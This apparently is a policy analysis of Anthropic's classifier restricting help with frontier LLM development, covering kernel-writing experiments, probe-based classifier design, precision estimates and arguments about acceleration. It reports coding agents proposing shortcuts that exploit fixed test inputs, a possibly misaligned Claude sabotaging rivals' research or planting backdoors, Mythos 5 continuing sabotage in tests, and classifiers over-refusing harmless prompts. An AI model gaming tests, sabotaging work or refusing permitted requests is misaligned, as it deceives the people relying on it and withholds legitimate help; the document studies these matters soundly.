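GPT-5.2 improved far more than DeepSeek-V3.2 did with the same system. This may be the best evidence for restricting only the strongest models, because a rival that knew the method would still have needed a model good enough to use it. But both models are now old, and newer ones may be good enough.

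Models have similar problems with TPUs. Tschand and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, 144 attempts at each of 50 tasks. It wrote a correct kernel for only 13 tasks without feedback, 32 with error messages and timings, and 48 with selected documentation as well. The documentation raised the share of correct attempts from 5.8% to 37.3%. Without it, the model often invented Pallas functions or misused real ones.

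Speed was harder to achieve. On the eight operations with expert kernels, the best AI system's kernels were on average 1.60 times as fast as XLA's code, compared with 2.08 times for the experts' kernels, and the system failed to produce correct kernels for two forms of attention. Tschand and colleagues conclude that a lack of information held the models back more than a lack of reasoning ability. But a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same documentation, raised the average speed-up on five of the tasks from 1.59 to 3.82. Both models are older than the current Gemini 4 generation.

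The most recent experiment used much stronger models on a much less familiar chip. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to speed up three kernels on RNGD, an accelerator from FuriosaAI. RNGD has its own programming language, which is new and has little documentation. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra worked on the task for 12 days in September 2026, with up to 36 running at once.

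The agents first taught themselves about the chip by summarising the manual, running small programs to measure the hardware, and turning compiler errors into a list of rules, which eventually had 141 entries. They then wrote all the kernels. On average, the final versions were 9.3 times as fast as the organisers' baseline, and the entry came seventh of 79 on the public leaderboard. It is unclear how many of the other teams also used AI, so the ranking does not compare AI with human engineers.

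Chun also estimated the minimum time for each kernel, based on how fast the chip can move the model's weights. The final kernels took 1.11 to 1.25 times that long. This ratio is more informative than the 9.3-fold speed-up, which depends on the baseline. One kernel improved 19-fold and another less than 4-fold, mainly because their baselines were so different, but both ended up near their estimated minimum.

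The agents also proposed cheating. The competition initially used the same test inputs every time, so the agents suggested kernels that skipped some of the work by relying on known properties of those inputs. Chun's team accepted these shortcuts at first, then banned them and excluded all 44 affected entries from the results. New test inputs from the organisers would have exposed most of these entries.

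Published work covers Trainium and AMD chips too. AccelOpt, one of the earlier systems that Chun describes, gives a model a programming guide for Trainium, has it write 144 candidates in each of 16 rounds, and keeps the six best each time. In *AgentKernelArena*, AMD's own test of coding agents, published in July 2026, Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues argue that most public evidence is a cherry-picked demonstration on a single kernel. That criticism applies more to Chun's work, which covers one chip and three kernels, than to Zheng's and Tschand's, which covers many tasks.

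### Which chips are "non-standard"?

Since Anthropic's help pages don't name the chips, any specific reading is an inference.

Nvidia's chips are probably standard. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,876 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It reports signs of Nvidia training hardware for 1,581 of them, more than for any other maker. At least 40% had no recoverable sign of any chip. Fable 5's KernelBench-Mega result also suggests that its classifiers allowed kernel work for an Nvidia chip, though Anthropic's June system card did not yet list kernels.

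The restriction may be aimed at Chinese accelerators, the reading that best fits Anthropic's other policies. The company does not sell Claude in China and supports export controls on advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), a witness at a US Senate hearing, called access to such chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap in AI. Better kernels would weaken the controls by letting Chinese developers get more performance from the chips they can still buy. Huawei's Ascend, which Chinese developers already use for some training, is the obvious candidate. Ríos and colleagues also tracked six other Chinese makers, including Cambricon and Moore Threads. But "non-standard" would be an odd name for this group, and Anthropic refers to China openly in its other policies.

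The list may include rivals' in-house chips because restricting kernel writing for them would slow particular competitors. This explanation fits Meta's MTIA well, since Meta designed it for its own use, but Meta already has an AI system for writing kernels, KernelEvolve. The explanation is less convincing for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic uses both companies' chips. When it announced in August 2026 that it would design its own, it planned to keep using them, according to Channel Insider's *Why Anthropic’s Chips Matter for the Channel* (2026). Chips that Anthropic relies on would be strange examples of non-standard hardware. Still, other developers use them too, so a commercial motive for restricting them is possible.

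**New designs.** Anthropic lists kernels directly after accelerator design. Chip designers need kernels to test how well a chip runs real models, and they can't sell it to many customers without good software. "Non-standard" is also a natural way to describe a chip that few people use. On this reading, Anthropic would be restricting help for anyone, in any country, trying to create an alternative to the established accelerators.

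Chun's experiment is weak evidence against the broadest version of this reading. RNGD is recent, uncommon and poorly documented, and Opus 5.5 is one of the models with the restriction, yet Chun's account of what went wrong mentions no refusals or switches to another model. But Anthropic may have added the kernel rule later, or the classifier may have missed the requests or allowed them because the kernels were for running a fairly small model. Anthropic also says it is working on using "account trust signals", so it may not treat every customer alike.

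The three readings overlap. A new Ascend chip, for example, is Chinese, comes from a company that also develops language models, and is a new design. Chinese accelerators seem the most likely target given Anthropic's policies, but new designs fit the wording better. There is too little public evidence to choose between the readings with confidence.

### Why kernels are hard to restrict

The same kernel can serve many purposes. Matrix multiplication works the same way in a frontier language model, a university experiment and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Tschand and colleagues' 50 tasks include operations from the language models Llama and DeepSeek-V3 and one from the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold2. An engineer could use similar techniques to write kernels for all of them.

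Companies that only run models need fast kernels too. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a megakernel that serves a small coding model on one H100, 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast as vLLM, a popular open-source program for the same job. The Next Web (2026) reported that in June, while the hidden safeguard was briefly in place, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference (running finished models). Anthropic's examples of restricted work did not include inference. The cause may have been the safeguard or a weakness in the model.

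Kernel code also gives few clues about the size of the project. A request for training software that runs on thousands of chips suggests a frontier developer, but most kernels run on a single chip, and the same code can train a small model or a very large one. The dimensions of the matrices may give a hint, but academics often copy them from large models to make their tests realistic, as Tschand and colleagues did with Llama.

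The type of chip a kernel is written for is much easier to recognise than the kernel's purpose. Ríos and colleagues identified training hardware partly by searching for software names, such as "cann" and "hccl" for Ascend, and a classifier could check kernel requests in a similar way. Anthropic may restrict kernels by chip for this reason, and because doing so spares most of the people who write ordinary GPU code. The rule would still catch a student writing Ascend kernels for a small model, and it would miss a frontier developer writing kernels for Nvidia chips.

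Kernel writing is also unusually easy to automate by trial and error, because a program can check whether the output is correct and measure how fast the kernel runs. A weaker model can make many attempts and keep the best, which reduces the effect of sending a flagged request to Opus 5. Extra attempts do not always make up for a weaker model, however, as the large difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in Zheng's experiment shows.

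## How the classifiers decide, and what their mistakes cost

Anthropic has not published the design of the classifier it uses to detect frontier LLM development. It has published the design of a classifier that blocks questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls Fable 5's new classifiers an extension of that kind of work in its launch post for the model. The classifier for AI development probably resembles the weapons classifier, but the published error rates apply only to the weapons classifier.

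### How the weapons classifier works

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may help with. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic generates artificial conversations from the rules and trains the classifier on them. Anthropic reports that the first version of the classifier raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

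*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage replacement that needs less computation. The first stage is a linear probe. A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token it reads or writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score for how likely the conversation is to be harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

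The probe scores every token, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. It therefore averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one alarming word isn't enough to trigger a flag. Its training also heavily penalises confidently scoring harmless text as harmful. It still flagged benign scientific requests more often than separate classifier models did.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. This classifier reads the user's prompt and Claude's answer so far. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

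Anthropic tested the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025. Out of every million queries, the probe passed about 55,000 to the second stage, and the whole system flagged about 500. The second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it, so the probe could very often be wrong without users noticing.

Other developers use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which a probe followed by a language model did nearly as well as the language model alone, while using little more compute than the probe. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage screens for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's screens for attempts to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's classifier for AI development may be closer to OpenAI's design in this respect, since the revised June system card describes it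 as detecting "topics".

### What is public about the classifier for AI development

This classifier checks everything the model reads, not only the user's message. It can also stop an answer partway through, which suggests that, like the weapons classifier, it keeps scoring the answer while Claude writes it. Anthropic has not said whether it includes a probe, where the threshold is, or what rules it was trained on.

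The rules matter most because they are harder to write for AI development than for weapons. A student training a small model may need the same code as a company training a frontier model, whereas a chemistry student and someone making nerve agents need different answers. For AI development, the classifier therefore has to rely on context, which may contain few clues.

In the revised June card, Anthropic says it "prioritized robustness and coverage" in the first visible version so that it could launch sooner, and would improve precision (the share of flags that are correct) afterwards.

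### The base-rate problem

Most of a classifier's flags can be wrong, even if it rarely makes mistakes, when what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose that 300 of every million requests to Claude are for frontier LLM development, and that the classifier correctly flags 90% of them, or 270. If it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,700 requests, it makes about 1,000 wrong flags, and only 21% of all its flags are correct.

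| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 270 | about 1,000 | 21% |
| 0.05% | 270 | about 500 | 35% |
| 0.01% | 270 | about 100 | 73% |
| 0.003% | 270 | about 30 | 90% |

The figure of 300 is an assumption. It matches the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect, but that estimate presumably included some wrong flags. The true number could therefore be lower, which would reduce precision in every row.

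The weapons system in the second row flagged 0.05% of all queries, including correct flags, so its false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%. If the classifier for AI development had a false positive rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

Anthropic says on its help pages that this category had one of its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, and refers to "low volumes of false positives" in *Refusals and fallback*, a page for software developers. Both statements are compatible with any row of the table. The first compares this category with others such as cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates. The second is about the total number of false positives, which can be low for a classifier of a rare activity even if most of its flags are wrong.

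A broad rule can have a low false positive rate and still block a lot of harmless work, depending on how false positives are defined. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives in cybersecurity as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and treats them separately from harmless uses that it blocks on purpose as a safety margin. If Anthropic counts the same way for AI development, blocking a student's harmless kernel for a restricted chip is not a false positive, because the rule covers that kernel.

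A false positive rate averaged over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. A request for a cake recipe will almost never look like frontier LLM development, while a request to repair a training script might. Suppose 2% of requests concern machine learning and all the false positives are among them. An overall false positive rate of 0.1% then means that 5% of harmless machine-learning requests get flagged. Even at 0.003% overall, about 0.15% of these requests would be flagged, or one in 670. A coding agent that sends 200 such requests in a session would have a 26% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the flags were independent. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent sends the same files repeatedly, so fewer sessions would be affected but each would have more flags.

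### What it would take to check

Anthropic could measure precision with a small sample. It keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so it could draw 100 flagged requests at random and have independent reviewers judge each one against a written definition of the category. That would easily be enough to distinguish a precision of 21% from one of 90%. To give a false positive rate, Anthropic would also have to publish how many requests it screened and how many it flagged, ideally with separate figures for machine-learning work.

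Missed requests are harder to count. In the example, the classifier misses 30 requests among the nearly one million it lets through, so a random sample of a few thousand would probably contain none of them. Reviewers would have to focus on requests that scored just below the threshold, and only Anthropic can identify those.

An outsider can estimate the classifier's false positive rate by sending harmless requests and counting the refusals. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with multiple-choice exam questions, using Opus 4.8 as the control. The result may become outdated, because Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. It also may not apply to work on training infrastructure, since few exam questions resemble it. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.003%, a tester would have to send about 100,000 suitable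 requests without a single flag.

### What a wrong flag costs

When a classifier wrongly flags a request, Opus 5 usually answers instead of the model the user chose. For many questions the difference is small. One user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 in June while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The work was good enough that the user would not have known about the switch without the notice. This happened under the visible version. It looks like a mistake by the classifier for AI development, although the user did not say which category the notice gave.

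Mistaken flags do more harm in long tasks. If an API customer has set up fallback on Anthropic's servers, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, even if they are harmless. The weaker model also can't read Fable 5.1's earlier private reasoning, so it must continue from the visible text alone. If an agent starts other agents, each of them needs its own fallback setting. Otherwise, a flag leaves that agent's part of the task without an answer.

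How precise the classifier needs to be depends on how much harm its mistakes do. At 21% precision, Anthropic weakens about 3.7 harmless answers for every restricted one. That is worthwhile only if the good from weakening a restricted answer is at least 3.7 times the harm from weakening a harmless one. At 90% precision, the restriction could be worthwhile even if the good were only a ninth of the harm. Falling back to Opus 5 instead of refusing does not help much with this comparison. Because the user still gets an answer, mistakes do less harm, but correct flags are also less effective.

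### Reports of mistaken flags

Most documented complaints about Fable 5 concern other categories. On June 10, the day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable answered it normally by the time the article appeared. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, who studies disease modelling at the Gates Foundation, describes a switch on the first turn of almost every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

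Organisations that test models had the same trouble on a larger scale. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in one widely used index, and most of those were science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI, another tester, found that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when it counted refusals as failures. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one includes help from Opus 4.8, and the lower one mainly reflects how often the classifiers triggered.

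SemiAnalysis's complaint about GPU inference did concern AI engineering, but it dates from when the safeguard was hidden, so the firm had no notice to show whether Anthropic had intervened. Anthropic expected very few false positives from that version (Willison, 2026), but users had no way to report those that occurred. Now that the safeguard is visible, users can at least see the category and send feedback. There have been few public complaints involving AI development since the change, which may mean that the classifier is fairly accurate, that few people do work that triggers it, or that those who do find Opus 5 good enough.

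### Which tasks fall inside the restriction

Anthropic's descriptions of the restricted category differ in breadth. The help page for Fable refers to a "narrow set" of tasks. The developer page, *Refusals and fallback*, describes a flagged request as one that "could help with the development of competing AI models", and adds that harmless machine-learning work can also be flagged.

In June a spokesperson gave The Register a third description, which Silicon Canals reports covered data pipelines for frontier-scale language models and kernels for certain non-standard chips. So kernels were part of the intended scope in the week of the release, although neither version of the June system card mentions them. Silicon Canals also reports that Anthropic presented the restriction as a way to keep foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to train competing models faster. This supports the reading that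 "non-standard chips" means Chinese accelerators, but does not confirm it.

The table applies the narrower wording of the help pages to six common kinds of work.

| Task | Inside the restriction? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a kernel for a custom chip, to train a frontier language model | Clearly in, if it is one of the chips Anthropic means | The chip might count as standard |
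| Writing a cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines | Disputed | In if it mainly manages large training runs; out if it serves any kind of computing job |
| Optimising inference | Disputed | More likely in if the work involves kernels for a restricted chip |
| Contributing to PyTorch | Clearly out for most changes | Disputed for the parts that split training across machines |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Clearly out for an ordinary project | A very large project to build a rival to Claude |
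| Building interpretability tools, which show how a model works internally | Clearly out | Disputed if the tools need new software for running a very large model across many chips |

Inference is disputed because it is also part of training. During reinforcement learning, a model generates a huge number of responses for the developer to score, so running the model faster also speeds up training. An engineer speeding up a customer-service chatbot may make the same change to the same program as one speeding up reinforcement learning at a frontier company.

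The developer page's wording could restrict all six tasks. Many developers train their models with PyTorch, so almost any improvement to it "could help" one of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic says that most AI development is unaffected, and no refusals were reported in Chun's kernel experiment. Both suggest that the classifier does not apply this wording literally. But a customer who wants to know in advance whether a project is allowed has only Anthropic's descriptions to go by.

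### Topic, user or scale

Anthropic's published rules restrict AI development mainly by topic. This is practical because a classifier can often recognise a topic from a single request, without knowing who sent it. But people with very different purposes work on the same topics.

Restricting a narrower topic can make a classifier trigger much less often. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's did, and the share of tasks flagged on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Part of the improvement came from a rule change that lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic could similarly narrow its restrictions on AI development by naming the chips whose kernels it restricts, or by stating that inference is allowed.

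Anthropic could also restrict by user, as it did when it cut off OpenAI. Combining this with the topic classifier would greatly reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose Anthropic ran the classifier only on a group of accounts in which 1% of requests were restricted, instead of 0.03%. With the same 90% detection rate and 0.1% false positive rate, a million requests from these accounts would produce 9,000 correct flags and about 990 wrong ones, raising precision from 21% to 90%. Anthropic may already be moving in this direction, since it says it is taking "account trust signals" into account to block fewer legitimate requests.

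But Anthropic would have to know which accounts belong in the group. A company willing to use thousands of fraudulent accounts, as in the distillation campaigns, would not identify itself as a frontier developer. Restricting by user would work best against companies that are open about who they are, and these may not be the ones Anthropic worries about most. It would also require Anthropic to collect more information about its other customers.

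The third option is to restrict by scale, which is closest to the ordinary meaning of "frontier". California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a two-millionth of the threshold. A rule based on scale would exempt nearly all students, academics and small companies, whatever topic they worked on.

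Anthropic can't measure that scale directly, because the training usually runs on someone else's computers. The same script may run on eight chips or eight thousand, depending on one setting. A coding agent often reads configuration files and logs that show the size of a training run, and the classifier reads them too, so it could use them to judge scale. A short question about a bug may give no indication of scale, and a kernel usually gives very little. Scale would therefore be a reasonable test for distributed training infrastructure, where the files often show it, but a poor one for kernels.

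## The case for restricting: not speeding up developers with weaker safeguards

Anthropic's stated reason for restricting help with frontier LLM development is safety. It does not want Claude to speed up developers who take fewer precautions than it does. Taken together, the statements of Anthropic and its defenders make this argument:

1. Strong models speed up the building of new models.
2. Faster development leaves less time to make AI safe.
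3. A public model offers this speed to everyone, including developers with weaker safeguards.
4. Contract terms bind only the developers who respect them.
5. The company should therefore withhold the help by technical means.

### How well the premises hold up

In the original June 9 text of its system card, Anthropic justified the restriction by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the same card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. thezvi saw a tension between treating rivals' use of the model as a safety threat and rating the model below the level at which Anthropic considers automated research dangerous.

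The threshold is high, however. Anthropic describes it as automation doubling the pace of AI progress, and in June it said AI's effect on its own work was "well short" of that. A rival could gain useful speed from a model far below the threshold, so the two judgements are compatible. But they imply that the restriction withholds a moderate speed-up rather than a dramatic one.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks published in February, Anthropic predicted that some other frontier developers would use Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time. Some of them may well have weaker safeguards. Elon Musk has said that his company xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But the published rules apply by topic, regardless of a developer's safeguards, so a company with better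 safeguards than Anthropic's would get the same fallback.

Anthropic argues that a model distilled from one of its own is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Distillation therefore links Anthropic's models to unsafe ones more directly than engineering help does. A kernel or a data pipeline has no safeguards to lose, and the rival decides separately how to make its model safe. Help with engineering can bring an unsafe model sooner, but it doesn't make the model unsafe.

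The premise about contracts is stronger. A rule that only honest developers obey slows them down and gives dishonest ones an advantage. Anthropic made this point in the June card, writing that classifiers avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* explains that closing accounts does little to correct the imbalance, because proxy services earn money for each access they sell and will keep opening accounts while the business is profitable and the legal risk is small. A classifier can check a request whichever account it comes from. Still, a developer that ignores a contract will presumably also try to reword its requests until they pass, so the failure of contracts doesn't show that classifiers will succeed.

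### Anthropic's own doubts about acceleration

For its reasons, the revised June card refers readers to "Acceleration dynamics", a short section of the February *Risk Report*. Anthropic writes there that by developing powerful models it may help others do so faster, in three ways:

- Other developers may distil its models.
- They may obtain its intellectual property through leaks, or work out how to improve their own models by studying Claude.
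- Its commercial success may attract investment to AI, and its orders for computing power may lead suppliers to build more.

The list does not include an engineer at a rival company asking Claude to write training code. When Anthropic cited this section in June, it applied a general worry to a case the section did not mention. The August *Risk Report* does cover that case. According to thezvi, Anthropic now counts rivals' use of Claude in their own AI development among the ways it speeds others up.

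The restriction doesn't address most of the other ways a company can speed up its competitors. Fable 5 showed competitors what was possible and gave investors a reason to fund them, whether or not they could use it to write kernels. A company whose main aim was to avoid speeding up others would also have to consider releasing fewer or weaker models.

In February, Anthropic wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall, or whether it does more good than harm. A footnote gives three reasons on each side.

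| Why faster development may raise risk | Why faster development may lower risk |
|---|---|
| Researchers have less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous | Democracies may keep their current lead in AI over authoritarian regimes |
| Developers have fewer chances to practise and improve safety measures before AI becomes very strong | Developers are more likely to reach advanced AI with something like today's methods, which tend to avoid the training most likely to produce dangerous goals |
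| The rest of the world has less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it | Advanced AI is more likely to arrive before hardware is extremely plentiful, which could make progress even faster and imbalances of power worse |

These considerations only partly support the restriction. Preserving the lead of democracies is a reason to withhold help from Chinese developers but to give it to American ones, and a classifier that sorts requests by topic does not distinguish between the two. The points about training methods and hardware are reasons not to slow anyone down.

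In the June card, Anthropic is still "uncertain about the severity of these risks". Its concern about developers with weaker safeguards could be justified even if faster progress is harmless on average, because progress might be dangerous only at careless companies. In that case, a rule that slows careful rivals as well as careless ones is poorly targeted.

In February, Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions that the risks from its models were low, and admitted they were inherently hard to quantify. It hoped to make progress on distillation in particular, but did not propose restricting engineering help.

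### What changed in August

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low in February, but by August it had raised the rating to low and was less confident in it, according to thezvi. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeing signs that its models' ability to do research and development on their own was accelerating.

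The August report also makes clearer that Anthropic most fears AI-driven research in which each improvement helps produce the next. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the report describes this process as producing an "effective scaleup" of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. It treats a doubling of the pace as only a "potential early warning".

If progress did compound in this way, even a modest speed-up could matter a great deal, because it would bring forward every later improvement. That is probably the best reason to restrict a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, but it concerns future models. In June, Mythos 5 was about as far above the long-term trend on Anthropic's index of capabilities as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that this was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

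Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had a stronger model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. thezvi suggests several possible reasons, including that the model may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may worry about accelerating others. If that worry was part of the decision, Anthropic has gone much further with Model 2 than with Fable 5, since outsiders can't use Model 2 at all.

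### A misaligned model in a rival's research

The June card describes a separate danger, that Claude itself might have harmful aims and undermine research at another well-resourced AI developer. Anthropic compares this with the risks of using Claude in its own research, where a misaligned model might distort safety research, hide a backdoor in code or poison the data for a later model.

Anthropic gives three reasons to think the risk is limited. The first two count as moderate in its assessment, and the last as weak:

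- Claude probably has no consistent goal that would lead it to do this.
- Few frontier developers should be using Claude for such work, because the terms of service forbid it and the new restriction reduces the incentive.
- The developer's own staff would probably notice serious sabotage, although Anthropic can monitor Claude much less well at other companies than at its own.

The restriction therefore reduces this risk only slightly. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, which is also a Claude model. If Anthropic's training had given several of its models the same harmful aim, replacing one with another would not remove the danger, although a weaker model might be worse at hiding what it was doing. The benefit would be larger if rivals stopped using Claude for this work altogether. Anthropic's examples of restricted work are also mostly infrastructure and hardware, and do not include safety research,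 where sabotage could do great harm.

Anthropic ran what it calls "very lightweight" tests and found no reason to expect its models to behave very differently when working for other developers, though they tended to speak more favourably of Anthropic and its leaders. Outside testers, however, showed Mythos 5 a task in which the first steps already compromised a piece of research, and it continued the sabotage more often than earlier models had. Anthropic gives this result limited weight because the testers, not the model, had written those first steps.

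The hidden version of the safeguard would have made real sabotage harder to detect, because an engineer at a rival company who noticed that Claude's code was subtly poor could have attributed it to the safeguard. With a visible fallback, the engineer can see when the safeguard is active, so subtly poor code at other times would be suspicious.

### The call for an option to slow down

On June 4, five days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They argue that AI is already speeding up AI development and could eventually design its own successors without human involvement. In that case, flaws in today's models might become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lost control.

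Favaro and Clark write that an effective slowdown would probably be good because it would give people more time to deal with the consequences. They want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. Clark told CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, as Quartz (2026) reports. He and Favaro want to create the means for a pause, which is less than the global pause Anthropic is urging according to the headline of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. They expect Anthropic to take part in a pause if other developers near the frontier do so too and can prove it.

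Such a pause would need well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides, and they would have to check on one another. Checking is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite arms-control treaties as evidence that verification is possible, but add that the treaty arrangements took decades to build.

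They doubt that a pause by one company would achieve much. Anthropic could pause immediately, but that would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion they want. They also warn that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

The article's reasoning suggests why Anthropic might favour a restriction like the one on Fable 5, though the article does not argue for it. Anthropic can restrict its own models without a treaty or inspectors, and doing so does not let less cautious developers catch up. But the restriction is a poor substitute for a pause, because it gives society no extra time if Anthropic itself keeps developing AI at full speed.

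Others who share the worry have drawn different conclusions. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic's restriction relies on withholding help rather than on this kind of openness between developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic is right to issue a warning but understated both the risks and the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

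### Defenders outside Anthropic

The most detailed independent defence comes from thezvi, who thinks Anthropic has "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from building frontier models with Fable or Mythos. thezvi suspects the motive is partly competitive and partly about safety, and considers both acceptable. thezvi also notes Anthropic's clarification that its main target was foreign adversaries, and adds that terms of service and account bans are "almost useless" against them.

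thezvi also disputes the comparison that many critics made. They compared Fable 5 with the same model without safeguards, but thezvi argues that Anthropic would never have released that model to the public. The realistic alternative was to offer everyone only Opus 4.8. On that view, a developer whose flagged request falls back to Opus 4.8 has lost nothing compared with the alternative, and gets the stronger model for everything else.

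This argument works best for the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In the revised June card, Anthropic also lists the classifier for AI development among the safeguards that let it release Fable 5 safely. But the company was unsure how severe the risks of acceleration were, and it later released Opus 5 without this classifier. So it is less clear that Anthropic would have withheld Fable 5 from the public only because rivals might use it for kernels or training software.

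Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes a similar view. According to thezvi, Ball thought Anthropic should have known better than to hide the safeguard, but considered its other interventions crude and, for now, basically necessary. thezvi agrees, and criticises Anthropic for presenting the hidden safeguard as purely a safety measure. These defences support Anthropic's right to restrict its product more than the claim that doing so makes the world safer, since a company may be entitled to refuse to help its competitors even if refusing doesn't reduce catastrophic risk.

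### The company does not slow itself

Anthropic continues to use its strongest models, without this restriction, for its own research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected mainly to this, in a statement Willison quotes in full. Howard argued that if a company wants to slow recursive self-improvement and has the best model, it should bar itself from using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said the frontier would then "by definition" not advance, and no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but he argues that Anthropic's policy does not follow from its own premises.

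An example with invented numbers shows how far this argument holds. Suppose the leading company needs 24 months of unaided work to reach a dangerous level of capability, and its rival needs 30. The strongest model makes either company's work 1.5 times as fast, and a company without it uses a weaker model that makes its work 1.2 times as fast. Real speed-ups would change over time.

| Who uses the strongest model for AI research | Leader reaches the level | Rival reaches the level | Leader's advantage |
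|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies | Month 16 | Month 20 | 4 months |
| Only the leader (Anthropic's policy) | Month 16 | Month 25 | 9 months |
| Only the rival (Howard's proposal) | Month 20 | Month 20 | None |
| Neither company | Month 20 | Month 25 | 5 months |

In the example, Anthropic's policy more than doubles the leader's advantage but does not delay the first dangerous system. Howard's proposal delays it by four months but eliminates the lead. His claim that the frontier would stop is too strong, because the leader could continue with weaker tools and the rival could use the strongest model to overtake it. But his main point is right. If the danger lies in the overall pace of development, the leading company's own use of its best model matters most, and the restriction doesn't limit that use.

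The usual reply is that a lead gives a company time to work on safety. In the example, the leader could stop at month 16 and spend nine months making its system safe before the rival reached the same level. It could use those months to study a very capable system, the kind of research that Anthropic fears faster development would cut short. Anthropic also argues that a company at the frontier can make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, and that policymakers take its warnings more seriously.

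This reply assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety instead of getting further ahead. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public and is not releasing Model 2, which is some evidence that it would delay a release. But it uses Model 2 internally, so withholding the model from customers does not slow its own research, and Axios reports that the company is "not slowing development broadly". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects to pause if others verifiably do the same. To use its lead for safety, the leader would have to pause while others continued, which Favaro and Clark say accomplishes much less. The reply would be much stronger if the leader publicly committed to stop at a stated level of capability, whatever its rivals did.

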